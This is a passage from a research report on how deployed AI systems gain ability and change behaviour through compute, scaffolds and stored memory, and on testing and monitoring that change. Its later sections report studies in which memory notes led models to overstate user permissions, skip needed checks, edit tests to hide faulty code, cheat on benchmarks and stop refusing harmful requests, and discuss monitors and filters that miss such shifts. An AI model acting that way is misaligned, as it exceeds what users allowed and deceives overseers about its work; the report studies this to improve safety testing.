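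How soon prices will fall that far is harder to say. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At those rates, the last row of the table would come three to five years after the first. A twentyfold fall, like the drop from $200 to $10 in the earlier bug example, would take five to seven years instead of six months.

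The literature often reports much faster declines, but these compare prices across different models. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, in data that run to early 2025. Users get most of that saving by switching to a newer, cheaper model that reaches the same score, which does not help someone who keeps the old model.

The price of a given model may not fall. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* notes that companies with closed models tend to leave the prices of older ones unchanged. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows AI prices, reports that some of Google's and OpenAI's new models have become more expensive. If the assistant's developer charges the same in June as in January, a programmer's $5 buys the same number of tokens in both months.

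The effect should be stronger for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that run the same weights compete on price and can pass on savings from better chips and software. A developer that releases weights therefore has less influence over how much computation people will be able to afford.

A better scaffold can also lower costs even if prices don't change. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, switching from a general scaffold to a task-specific one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. At Du's faster rate, prices would take more than seven years to fall that far.

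## Whether lessons kept in memory keep adding up

A bigger token budget helps the coding assistant as soon as somebody pays for it. Notes should help more over time, because they accumulate with each month of use. If the lessons keep adding up, the system will be better in June than in May, and no testing the previous December could have found its limit. If they stop adding up after the first few, the gain happens once and is much easier to allow for.

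In most experiments so far, performance rises quickly and then levels off. Interpreting this gain requires knowing whether the system would have done as well with the same instructions and an empty memory, and whether the saved lessons help with new kinds of tasks or only with tasks much like the ones that produced them.

### One note that solved a whole test

The most dramatic result comes from *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), in which a model answered a series of questions, each once, and kept a short file of strategies and code from one question to the next. Nobody told the model whether its answers were right, so it had to judge them itself before deciding what to write down.

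One test was the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. (From 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) works.) GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the file. Early in the series, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and ran nearly the same code on every later puzzle. With the same instructions and an empty file, it solved only 19%, so the stored program accounts for most of the gain.

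GPT-4o had not memorized answers, since the program works for any four numbers. But the whole gain came from one note containing that program, which left the model almost nothing more to learn. By the rule given earlier, the ability wasn't new, because a tester could have put the same program in the instructions on release day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but improved only from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic itself instead of using a program.

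### Comparing with an empty memory

On harder questions, a detailed prompt sometimes helped more than the memory did. Suzgun and colleagues wrote a prompt explaining how to solve problems and run code, and tested it with and without stored notes. The table gives their results for the version that looks up similar past questions. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

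| Model | Test | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt, empty memory | Detailed prompt and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2020–24 | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | AIME 2020–24 | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | Engineering questions | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

Claude's AIME score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the prompt alone. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from memory on any of these tests.

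It is also unclear what Claude learned on AIME. A benchmark designer interviewed by Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, said AIME problems share no structure, so solving one hardly helps with the next. Suzgun and colleagues think methods do carry over between similar problems, and Claude's notes recorded general solution strategies. If the designer is right, the notes may have worked mostly as better instructions, which a tester could also have written.

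### Streams of similar work

Memory has a better chance of helping when the work is repetitive. *CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, long streams of such work, including medical diagnoses, legal charges and database queries. After each task the system learned only whether it had succeeded. It stored its successful solutions and put one similar past case into the context window for each new task.

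Machine Heart's *How CASCADE Enables LLM Agents to Learn from Experience During Live Deployment* reports that, across 12 kinds of task, the model succeeded 48% of the time without memory, 64% when it reused similar cases from memory, and 67% when it also learned from results which case to pick. Most of the gain therefore came from storing and reusing cases.

The memory also did better on 9 of the 12 tasks than a system that trained an adapter on the same success signals, and about as well on the other three. That counts against the idea that a model's weights have to change for experience to be useful. But success signals alone give a training method little information, so other ways of training might have done better. The tasks also suit a memory of past cases. If a patient resembles an earlier one, the earlier diagnosis is often a good guess, and using it is closer to looking up an answer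 than to learning medicine. Looking up past cases would still be valuable in a clinic that sees the same illnesses every week.

Guo and colleagues describe the improvement as continuous, but they measure average success over the whole stream so far, which can keep rising after learning has stopped. Suppose the coding assistant fixes 50% of its first 100 bugs, then writes one good note and fixes 70% from then on. Its average rises to 60% after 200 bugs, 66% after 500 and 68% after 1,000, even though it learned nothing new during the last 900. Suzgun and colleagues also plot cumulative accuracy.

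Guo and colleagues also prove a "no-regret" guarantee. Regret is how far the system falls short of always making the best choice, and its average shrinks toward zero as the stream goes on. With the model fixed, the system's performance therefore approaches a limit, which is the best it could do by choosing cases well. The guarantee doesn't establish how high that limit is.

*OpsMem* (2026) uses a more informative measure. Two copies of a system built on Qwen3.5-27B diagnosed the same 120 computer failures in order. One added each validated diagnosis to its long-term memory, while the other kept the memory it started with. Over four successive groups of 30 failures, the learning copy got 0, 3, 1 and 5 more diagnoses exactly right than the fixed copy. That is roughly the pattern to expect if lessons add up, and the comparison with the fixed copy rules out later failures simply being easier.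 But the difference totals only nine diagnoses, and two or three lucky ones would be enough to produce the rise at the end.

### Practicing on old questions and testing on new ones

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept practice questions separate from test questions. Its system runs on a frozen Gemini 3.1 Flash and stores skills, which are folders of instructions and code. It started with five skills for basic jobs such as searching the web. A judge compared each answer with the correct one. After a wrong answer, the model worked out which skill had caused the error, rewrote it and tried the question again. When a skill kept failing, the model could replace it with a new one.

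They used questions from GAIA and from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight subjects:

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 100 | 788 |
| Score on the first attempt at practice | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Score at the end of practice | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| Skills in the library afterward | 41 | 235 |
| New questions in the test | 65 | 342 |
| Test score with the learned skills | 66.0% | 38.7% |
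| Test score of a version that never rewrote its skills | 52.3% | 17.9% |

The gains in practice are hard to interpret because the system got several tries at the same questions, with feedback each time on whether it had failed. Retrying alone would have produced some of the gains.

The test on new questions is more useful. On GAIA, the trained system scored 66.0%, about the same as its first attempt at the practice questions. If the two sets were equally hard, almost none of the 26-point improvement carried over to new questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the system never used most of its learned skills in the test, because no new question was similar enough to the practice questions for those skills to apply.

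On Humanity's Last Exam, skills learned from one biology question often helped with another. The full system's test score was 8 points above its first practice attempt and 21 points above the test score of a version that never rewrote its skills. That version also scored far below the full system's first practice attempt, so either the test questions were harder or switching off the rewriting hurt performance in some way beyond losing the lessons. The lessons themselves probably added between 8 and 21 points.

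*Towards Self-Evolving Agents* also reports lessons that carry over to other tasks. Its system, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviews its own work after each part of an office job and does better as it collects more lessons. Together, these results suggest that lessons transfer within a field, but that the transfer weakens quickly as tasks become less alike.

### Notes by people and notes by models

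Good notes clearly help frozen models. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents working with no skills, with skills that people prepared, and with skills that the model wrote. The model writes its skills in one session, and a fresh session does the task with only those skills as guidance. Across three combinations of model and scaffold, human-prepared skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points, while the model's own skills lowered it by 8 to 12.

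*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model in this comparison writes its skills after seeing the task and uses them at once. It has no earlier tasks to draw on. The result therefore shows that a model's advice to itself can do harm when the advice isn't based on experience, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn from notes on past tasks. The size of the harm is uncertain, since *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives an average loss of only 1.3 points for the same benchmark.

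Practice changes the picture. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. The paper reports these success rates on SkillsBench:

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the model for itself | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| From SkillCreator, an automatic method | 48.0% |
| From SkillEvolver, another automatic method | 54.5% |
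| Prepared by people | 56.4% |
| From Skill∞ | 60.7% |

So a machine can produce better notes than people do, at least on this benchmark. However, the winning skills were specific to each task, so this is evidence about mastering a known task and little evidence about new ones. Skills written by people also added only 11 points here, against 18 or more in the original comparison. Scores from different papers may not match because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that 79 of its 87 tasks also appear in an earlier set of 86, some with new instructions or skills.

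A stronger model can also write the notes. In *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a weak model passes hard questions to a strong one, which answers them and writes a reusable strategy for next time. The strategies improved the weak model's accuracy by up to 33%, and the system consulted the strong model up to 48% less often. The weak model wasn't trained further, but its strategies came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show how much a model can improve from its own experience.

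### Exams that build on earlier work

By late 2026, researchers had built benchmarks to test learning over a series of jobs. One of them is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 professionals helped write. It has 120 ladders of five assignments each, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent lists the bug fixes the team is missing, measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the result for security and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment after the first uses findings from earlier ones.

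The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold. All the models were frozen, and the agents kept their memories and skills from one ladder to the next. In one run, an agent could submit each assignment once. In a second run, it could revise a failed submission after learning which broad category of requirements it had missed. The best combination, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the assignments in the first run and 48% in the second. It completed 28 of the 120 ladders in the second run, where its results by level were as follows:

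| Level | Ladders where it attempted this level | Ladders where it passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

Much of the reason so few ladders were completed is the rule that one failure ends the ladder, so the small number doesn't by itself show that the model failed to learn. Opus 5 did not get steadily better or worse across the levels it reached. This is hard to interpret because assignments at higher levels have more requirements, while the ladders that continue to those levels are probably the ones that suit the model.

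The exam therefore measures how well today's agents handle connected work, but not how much their memories contribute. The researchers say that isolating this contribution would take a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each ladder. The choice of scaffold does matter. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw, but these scaffolds differ in many ways besides how they retain experience.

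Elaborate memory doesn't guarantee a good result either. Snorkel AI publishes a leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench, the benchmark mentioned earlier that tries to separate learning from prior ability. In one task, an agent fixes a series of problems in the same codebase and scores better if it needs fewer steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple notepad scores 29.1 overall, 9.4 points above the reference level implied by the leaderboard's figures. GPT-5.4 with *Agentic Context Engineering*, which divides the work among three roles, scores 19.8 and shows practically no gain. This isn't a clean comparison of the two memory methods because the models also differ.

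The division of labor may be too rigid. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets a model revise both its notes and the procedure for building them. This method reached higher accuracy in training than *Agentic Context Engineering* with 4.8 times fewer practice runs, and its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

### Why the gains level off or reverse

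A memory with no outside feedback can accumulate mistakes. On the engineering questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 53% to 44% when it kept one growing file of lessons without looking up past questions. Suzgun and colleagues observed that related questions tend to share errors, so a single rule improves or spoils the answers to a whole group of them.

A system also needs some successes to start with. Guo and colleagues found that every method failed when the small Qwen3-4B recommended medications, because the model was almost never right and so had nothing worth storing. GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with either kind of memory than with an ordinary prompt. Memory thus tends to help most when the model can already answer a fair number of questions correctly without it, and it seldom enables a model to get its first correct answer.

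As the store grows, finding the right note gets harder. Zhou and colleagues collected about 8,000 public skills and tested three ways of searching them. Keyword search ranked the right skill first for 32% of requests, a general-purpose search model for 54%, and a model trained for the purpose for 60%. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that, even with skills written by people, agents perform substantially worse when they have to pick the right skills from among distracting ones than when they are made to load the right ones.

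Many of the extra notes are redundant. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that noted in five different tasks that some services return their results one page at a time. Its developers merge such duplicates, which keeps the store small, and count how many tasks support each lesson, which shows which lessons have been confirmed more than once.

Loading a model's full history into the context window doesn't reliably improve its performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27% on AIME 2024 when Suzgun and colleagues gave it its full history, and 50% when they gave it a short file of selected lessons. GPT-4o did worse with its full history than with no memory at all.

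Condensing the history also loses information. Coding assistants often summarize a long session to make room, and later summarize the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three such rounds. If every round loses the same share, each keeps about 72%, and six rounds would leave about 14%. Corrections about how to do something and facts about the project were lost more often than general facts. Training the knowledge into the weights preserved 80.4% of it, but then the model is no longer frozen. Suzgun and colleagues also saw models delete part of their notes by replacing it with a remark that the previous content was preserved.

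Better engineering could fix much of this, but returns would probably still diminish. Zhou and colleagues explain their flattening curve by coverage. A stored skill helps with tasks close to the one it came from, so the first skills open up a lot of new ground and later ones fill small gaps. Suppose tasks can vary in d independent ways and the system has stored n cases, spread evenly. The typical distance from a new task to the nearest stored case is then proportional to

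n^(−1/d)

Halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many cases, where d is the number of ways tasks vary. That is four times as many for two ways and 1,024 times as many for ten. This would explain why memory works well on streams of similar cases and poorly on GAIA. A truly general note avoids the problem, as the Game of 24 program did, but few jobs have a note like that.

### What open-ended improvement would look like

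The longest runs on a single task come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed team. It covers about 38,000 hours of work by five models on 134 tasks, such as proving theorems, speeding up software and playing unfamiliar games. An agent works on one task for at least 12 hours, tests its own work as it goes and can submit it to a judge for a score. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a curve that the team calls log-sigmoid:

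S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent needs to reach half of it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. With invented values of 60 points for S_max, 2 hours for t_mid and 1 for β, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 4, 51 after 12 and 58 after 72, so the last 60 hours add only 7 points.

The fit is very close, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within a point. Agents also did better with one continuous run than with several fresh starts, so they were using what they had found out and not just making more attempts. But the shape of the curve is weaker evidence of a limit on learning than it seems. Scores on these tasks stop at 100, so every curve has to flatten eventually. The best score so far can't fall, so it hides any decline. Averaging also hides the long plateaus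 and sudden breakthroughs on single tasks.

An agent that gets better at one task for three days hasn't necessarily become better at the next one. The same limit applies to the test in *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), because the agent tries to improve by playing one text game several times in a row. This test resembles the experiment with a new game that would help settle the dispute about chess. He, Liu and colleagues still regard the inability to learn complex skills during use as a fundamental limitation of current agents.

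Showing open-ended improvement would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers would fix the weights and the scaffold, let a system work for months, and regularly test it on new tasks that it couldn't answer directly from memory. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the score could keep rising. An identical copy would take the same tests with only the memory it had at the start. Improvement would be open-ended if the gap between the two copies kept widening at a good pace long after the first easy lessons, and on tasks less and less like the earlier ones. If the gap stopped growing while there was still plenty of room to improve, memory would have given the system a one-time boost.

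None of these studies comes close to running that experiment. The comparison in *OpsMem* has the right control but covers only 120 failures, whereas a coding assistant doing ten tasks a day would complete 1,800 in six months. The *Continual Learning Exam* has the necessary variety but lacks the control. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours and covered only two models and 18 tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore say future evaluations should determine whether a system's abilities can grow indefinitely.

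## Whether safety test results still hold when the system changes

A release decision depends on both what a model can do and how it behaves. A model that could write malware is less dangerous if it reliably refuses to, so developers also test whether a model turns down harmful requests, tells the truth and avoids flattering its users. They usually run these tests with no scaffold and an empty memory. By June, the coding assistant has a new scaffold and months of notes, and either could have changed its behavior even though its weights are the same.

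### The same questions in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from six companies. Each model answered questions directly and in three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, and look at the result, for up to five rounds.
- The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the answer for bias, flattery and errors, after which the first copy may revise it once.
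- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

The questions came from four benchmarks. They cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. Gringras scored 60,112 answers as safe or unsafe. The last three columns give the change from the direct score, in percentage points:

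| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

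(Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy, on which the other models scored lowest, so its level isn't comparable with theirs.)

On average, map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, while the other two scaffolds made almost no difference. But these averages combine large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of safe answers from 49% to 32% but raised Llama 4's from 11% to 30%. The critic improved truthfulness by 4 points but lowered accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions where the text contains the answer.

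The wording of a scaffold's instructions can alone cause such changes. In a follow-up, Gringras compared three scaffolds that made the same four calls and differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest changed accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. The strongest lowered it by between 2 and 22 points for all six models, mostly because they more often wrongly answered that the text didn't say.

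### How much the question format explains

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options before the workers (the calls that answer the parts) received their prompts. Gringras traced 150 runs, half of which started from a question with visible options. At each worker position, at most five prompts still included the options. The workers therefore answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final call had to match their answers to one of the options.

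Question format affects scores even without a scaffold of this kind. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 34% to 53% on sycophancy, from 79% to 85% on truthfulness and from 94% to 99% on bias, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 85% to 76%. Some of this may come from the scoring, because a program read the chosen letters but a language model judged the open answers. The gaps also can't be subtracted from the map-reduce result, because removing the options made models look safer here, whereas map-reduce made most of them look less safe.

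A more direct experiment put the answer options back into the workers' prompts. Five models each answered 200 questions on truthfulness and bias. Together they gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The share recovered ranged from none for Llama 4 to 91% for Opus 4.6. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may have had its own effect, so the remaining 40% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the scaffold itself.

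Users rarely give a coding assistant lettered options, so map-reduce would probably do less harm there than one would expect from the 7.3 points, unless the scaffold lost something else important, such as a warning in the user's request. Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold. A developer can do that for its own products, but not for scaffolds that outsiders write later. The study covers everyday faults rather than dangerous abilities, and none of its scaffolds had a memory.

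### Changes that come from ordinary use

Long contexts can make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. As the text grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell, and GPT-5's stayed high. At 200,000 tokens, Grok couldn't complete even harmless tasks, which makes its drop in refusals less alarming.

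Reading can also change the opinions a model states. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which six models answered political questions before and after reading long texts by conservative or progressive authors. The models changed their stated position in 7% to 27% of cases. When the models did their own web research instead, they changed it in 2% to 11% of cases, and the smallest of those changes could easily be due to chance.

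These effects end with the session, but stored notes can carry a change into later sessions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong without anyone intending it. Some of the agents it tests retrain their own weights, but others keep the model frozen. One agent with a frozen model, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and summarized the strategies it had used. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

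Fazl Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar decline in refusals in a system whose weights keep changing. Shao and colleagues' result suggests that this can also happen when the weights are fixed, but doesn't show that the lessons caused the decline. The study compared them with an empty memory, and a similar amount of unrelated programming text might have had the same effect.

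In another experiment, a customer service agent went through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, with a safety test every ten rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. Rebuilding a scaffold to improve performance can also make a system less safe. After an automatic search for a better way to organize programming work, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36% to 6%. The winning design, which looked harmless, made three attempts and picked one. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

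The most relevant evidence for the coding assistant comes from tests of newer models in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). The models first did small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note for later sessions. The model then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment, where a quick check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

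Much of the problem arose when the models wrote the notes. Of 599 notes about permission, 93% described broader permission than the user had stated. Models that received the raw conversation instead of notes usually took fewer unsafe actions, but still far more than models with no memory.

Liang and colleagues also had models repair outdated tests for correct code. The models wrote in their notes that they should update a test when it fails. They were later given broken code with a correct test. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. With their notes, the models changed the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, compared with none of 15 without notes. On a benchmark that an agent can pass only by cheating, such notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Other notes affected Fable 5 more: with notes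 written after users complained about overly gentle feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

These results show that testing a system with an empty memory can miss a large change in behavior caused by one ordinary remark. The percentages don't estimate how often real users would come to harm, because Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures.

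A real assistant's behavior may also seem to drift because its work has changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on messages from the period before Enron collapsed. Unsafe replies accumulated, but this also happened with an agent that had no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing messages, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 tasks and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted only unsafe answers that the agent did not give without memory.

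In a simulated medical office and a simulated university office, with about 4,000 interactions each, these failures generally became more common as memory grew. In a typical failure, the agent used one person's information in a reply to another. Memory designs that searched widely through old records reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favored recent records stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. The researchers chose requests that had already caused problems in a pilot, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. Developers can apparently avoid much of this increase by limiting what the system retrieves, but the system then misses some useful memories.

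### Deliberate steering

Some users will deliberately try to change a system's behavior by arguing with it or planting misleading material in its memory. Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds, and GPT-5 changed its stated position on moral and safety questions in 73% of cases. After ordinary reading, GPT-5 changed its political answers in 14% of cases. The questions differed, so comparing the percentages gives only a rough idea of how much more effective persuasion is.

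*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents that start with misleading memories. Averaged over the models tested, agents failed in 76%, 75% and 80% of cases in three successive rounds, with no clear trend. When simulated users also rewarded the wrong behavior, the failure rate rose from 72% to 85% and then 88%. A system that learns from approval can therefore get steadily worse if users approve of the wrong behavior.

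Developers need to consider both accidental and deliberate changes, but testing for one reveals little about the other. Ordinary users produce harmful histories by accident, so how often this happens matters most. An attacker looks for a rare history that causes harm and can repeat it once they find it.

### Testing whole histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system's trajectory, the path it takes as it learns. Testers would run many copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects. Each copy would go through a different history of simulated work. Testers could write the history in advance, have simulated users react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next step. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning, test what each copy can do and how it tends to behave, then switch learning back on.

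Switching off learning during tests matters because the system could otherwise learn from them. Barez warns that a system tested continuously might learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe.

Here is one such history for the coding assistant, with invented results. It covers 1,200 tasks, or four months at ten a day, with a pause after every 300. At each pause, the testers copy the assistant and its notes, stop the copy from writing new ones, and give it the same two sets of test tasks:

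| Tasks done | What happened since the last pause | Difficult bugs fixed | Needed checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | 40% | 1% |
| 300 | The assistant noted that the payment test needs a database. | 45% | 1% |
| 600 | The user said not to ask before deleting old to-do files. The assistant noted "Don't ask before deleting." | 48% | 30% |
| 900 | Routine work | 50% | 34% |
| 1,200 | The user complained about a deleted file. The assistant limited its note to to-do files. | 51% | 4% |

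The skill score rises smoothly, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Testing only at the start and end would also miss it, because the assistant behaves badly only in the middle. As a control, testers should run the same tests on a second copy with an empty memory.

The testers would then use many such histories to train a monitor, a separate program that forecasts how the system will change. Let z(t) be the system's state after t tasks and b(t) its test results at that point. Each training example pairs z(t) and the next h tasks with the later results b(t + h). In the table, one example consists of the assistant's state after 300 tasks, the following 300 tasks, and the 30% result measured at the next pause. After release, the monitor would run on real assistants. If it predicted that one was likely to start skipping checks, the developer could stop that assistant from writing notes until someone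 had reviewed its notes.

In the sandbox, the testers know what the next 300 tasks are, but after release the monitor has to predict them, and its forecast can't be better than that prediction. The method also takes a lot of work, since a thousand histories of 1,200 tasks each come to 1.2 million tasks before testing begins.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues have built something close to a small part of this. Besides testing saved copies of memory, they trained a monitor that uses a request and the records retrieved for it to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. On new cases, it caught 97% of the failures in the medical office and 98% in the university office. Its other reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical office and 60% in the university office were false alarms. It also predicts only the next answer, which is much easier than forecasting the effect of a month's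 work.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two properties a learning system might have that would undermine their own proposal. One is sensitivity to small differences. Two assistants could start out almost identical and end up behaving very differently because one user wrote "no need to check with me" and the other added "on this one". In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference d(0) grows roughly as

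d(t) = d(0) × e^(λt)

where λ is a positive number. Suppose that differences double every 50 tasks, and that the monitor's picture of the assistant is off by a thousandth of the amount that would matter. Ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand, so forecasts fail after 500 tasks. Making the picture a thousand times more accurate would add only another 500.

Nobody has shown that AI systems with memory are chaotic in this sense. The service agent that collapsed after one refund shows that a single event can matter a lot, but that event was easy to see in the logs. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the earlier tasks, failures still generally increased with the amount stored, so average behavior across many users may be predictable even if a single user's assistant is not.

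The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. An assistant can keep up the habit of asking before it deletes files, because the user's regular answers remind it when to be careful. It can also settle into not asking, because it no longer gets those reminders and every deletion that causes no trouble seems to confirm its note that asking is unnecessary. If all the simulated users are patient, every run in the sandbox may settle into the first habit, and the testers won't discover the second.

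Good sandbox results can't rule out either property. Testers can reveal sensitivity by finding two nearly identical histories that diverge, or a bad end state by finding one history that leads to it. But to prove that neither exists, they would have to know something about every possible history. Ordinary safety tests have the same weakness, since no finite set of questions proves that a model always refuses harmful requests. Learning makes the problem harder because the model's answers can then depend on its history as well as on the question.

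Sandbox results can still put a limit on the risk. If 1,000 independent histories are a fair sample of real use and all end well, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of real histories end badly, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a million users, that allows for up to about 3,000 bad outcomes. If real users do things that the simulated ones never do, the limit doesn't hold.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers design systems to avoid these problems, for example by capping how much experience a system can build up, or by undoing recent learning when a monitor's forecasts become less certain. If the model is frozen, erasing the notes returns the system to the state the developer tested, but the user loses everything useful it had learned.

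### Whether output filters are enough

Trajectory testing would be unnecessary if existing safeguards could catch whatever a changed system does. Many products already filter requests and answers, and some developers also monitor a model's written reasoning. A system can do harm only through its outputs, and a filter can block a harmful output regardless of how the system came to produce it. The filter also doesn't learn from the user, so the user's remarks can't gradually weaken it.

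Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters should stay, but they expect a learning system to develop abilities and habits that filters miss or catch too late. Developers tune their monitors on the version they release. As the system changes, a monitor may raise alarms about things the system has since learned to handle correctly, or miss failures that the released version never showed.

Filters work best when an output is dangerous whoever receives it, as with instructions for making a biological weapon. Many of the failures described here don't involve such outputs. The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments came from harmless conversations, so a filter for malicious content had "nothing to catch". When the models hid broken safeguards, 79% of the altered tests differed from the correct ones only in the expected result. Because the same edit is correct when a test is out of date, a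 monitor has to work out whether the code does what it should, which was the assistant's original task.

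## How much allowance to make before release

If a model falls just short of a dangerous ability in a developer's tests, that isn't good enough, because people may get more out of the model later. The developer has to decide how far short is far enough before anyone has written the scaffolds and notes that users will have six months after release.

The decision usually concerns a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. A developer can still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it should first put those safeguards in place, such as stricter filters or tighter security around the weights.

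### Three ways to allow for later gains

The simplest allowance is a fixed safety margin. If M is the ability that testers measured, T is the threshold and k is the margin, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold when

k × M ≥ T

With a margin of 6, a model needs stronger safeguards once it reaches a sixth of the threshold. The rule is easy to apply, and outsiders can check whether a company followed it. But it assumes that later gains stay within the margin for every model and every kind of task. In AISI's experiments, a larger token budget barely improved medical advice but made the time horizon for hacking seven times as long, so a margin that suits one would be far too large or too small for the other. A margin also needs a scale on which "six times better" makes sense. For example, a model that already solves 20% of a set of problems can't solve six times as many.

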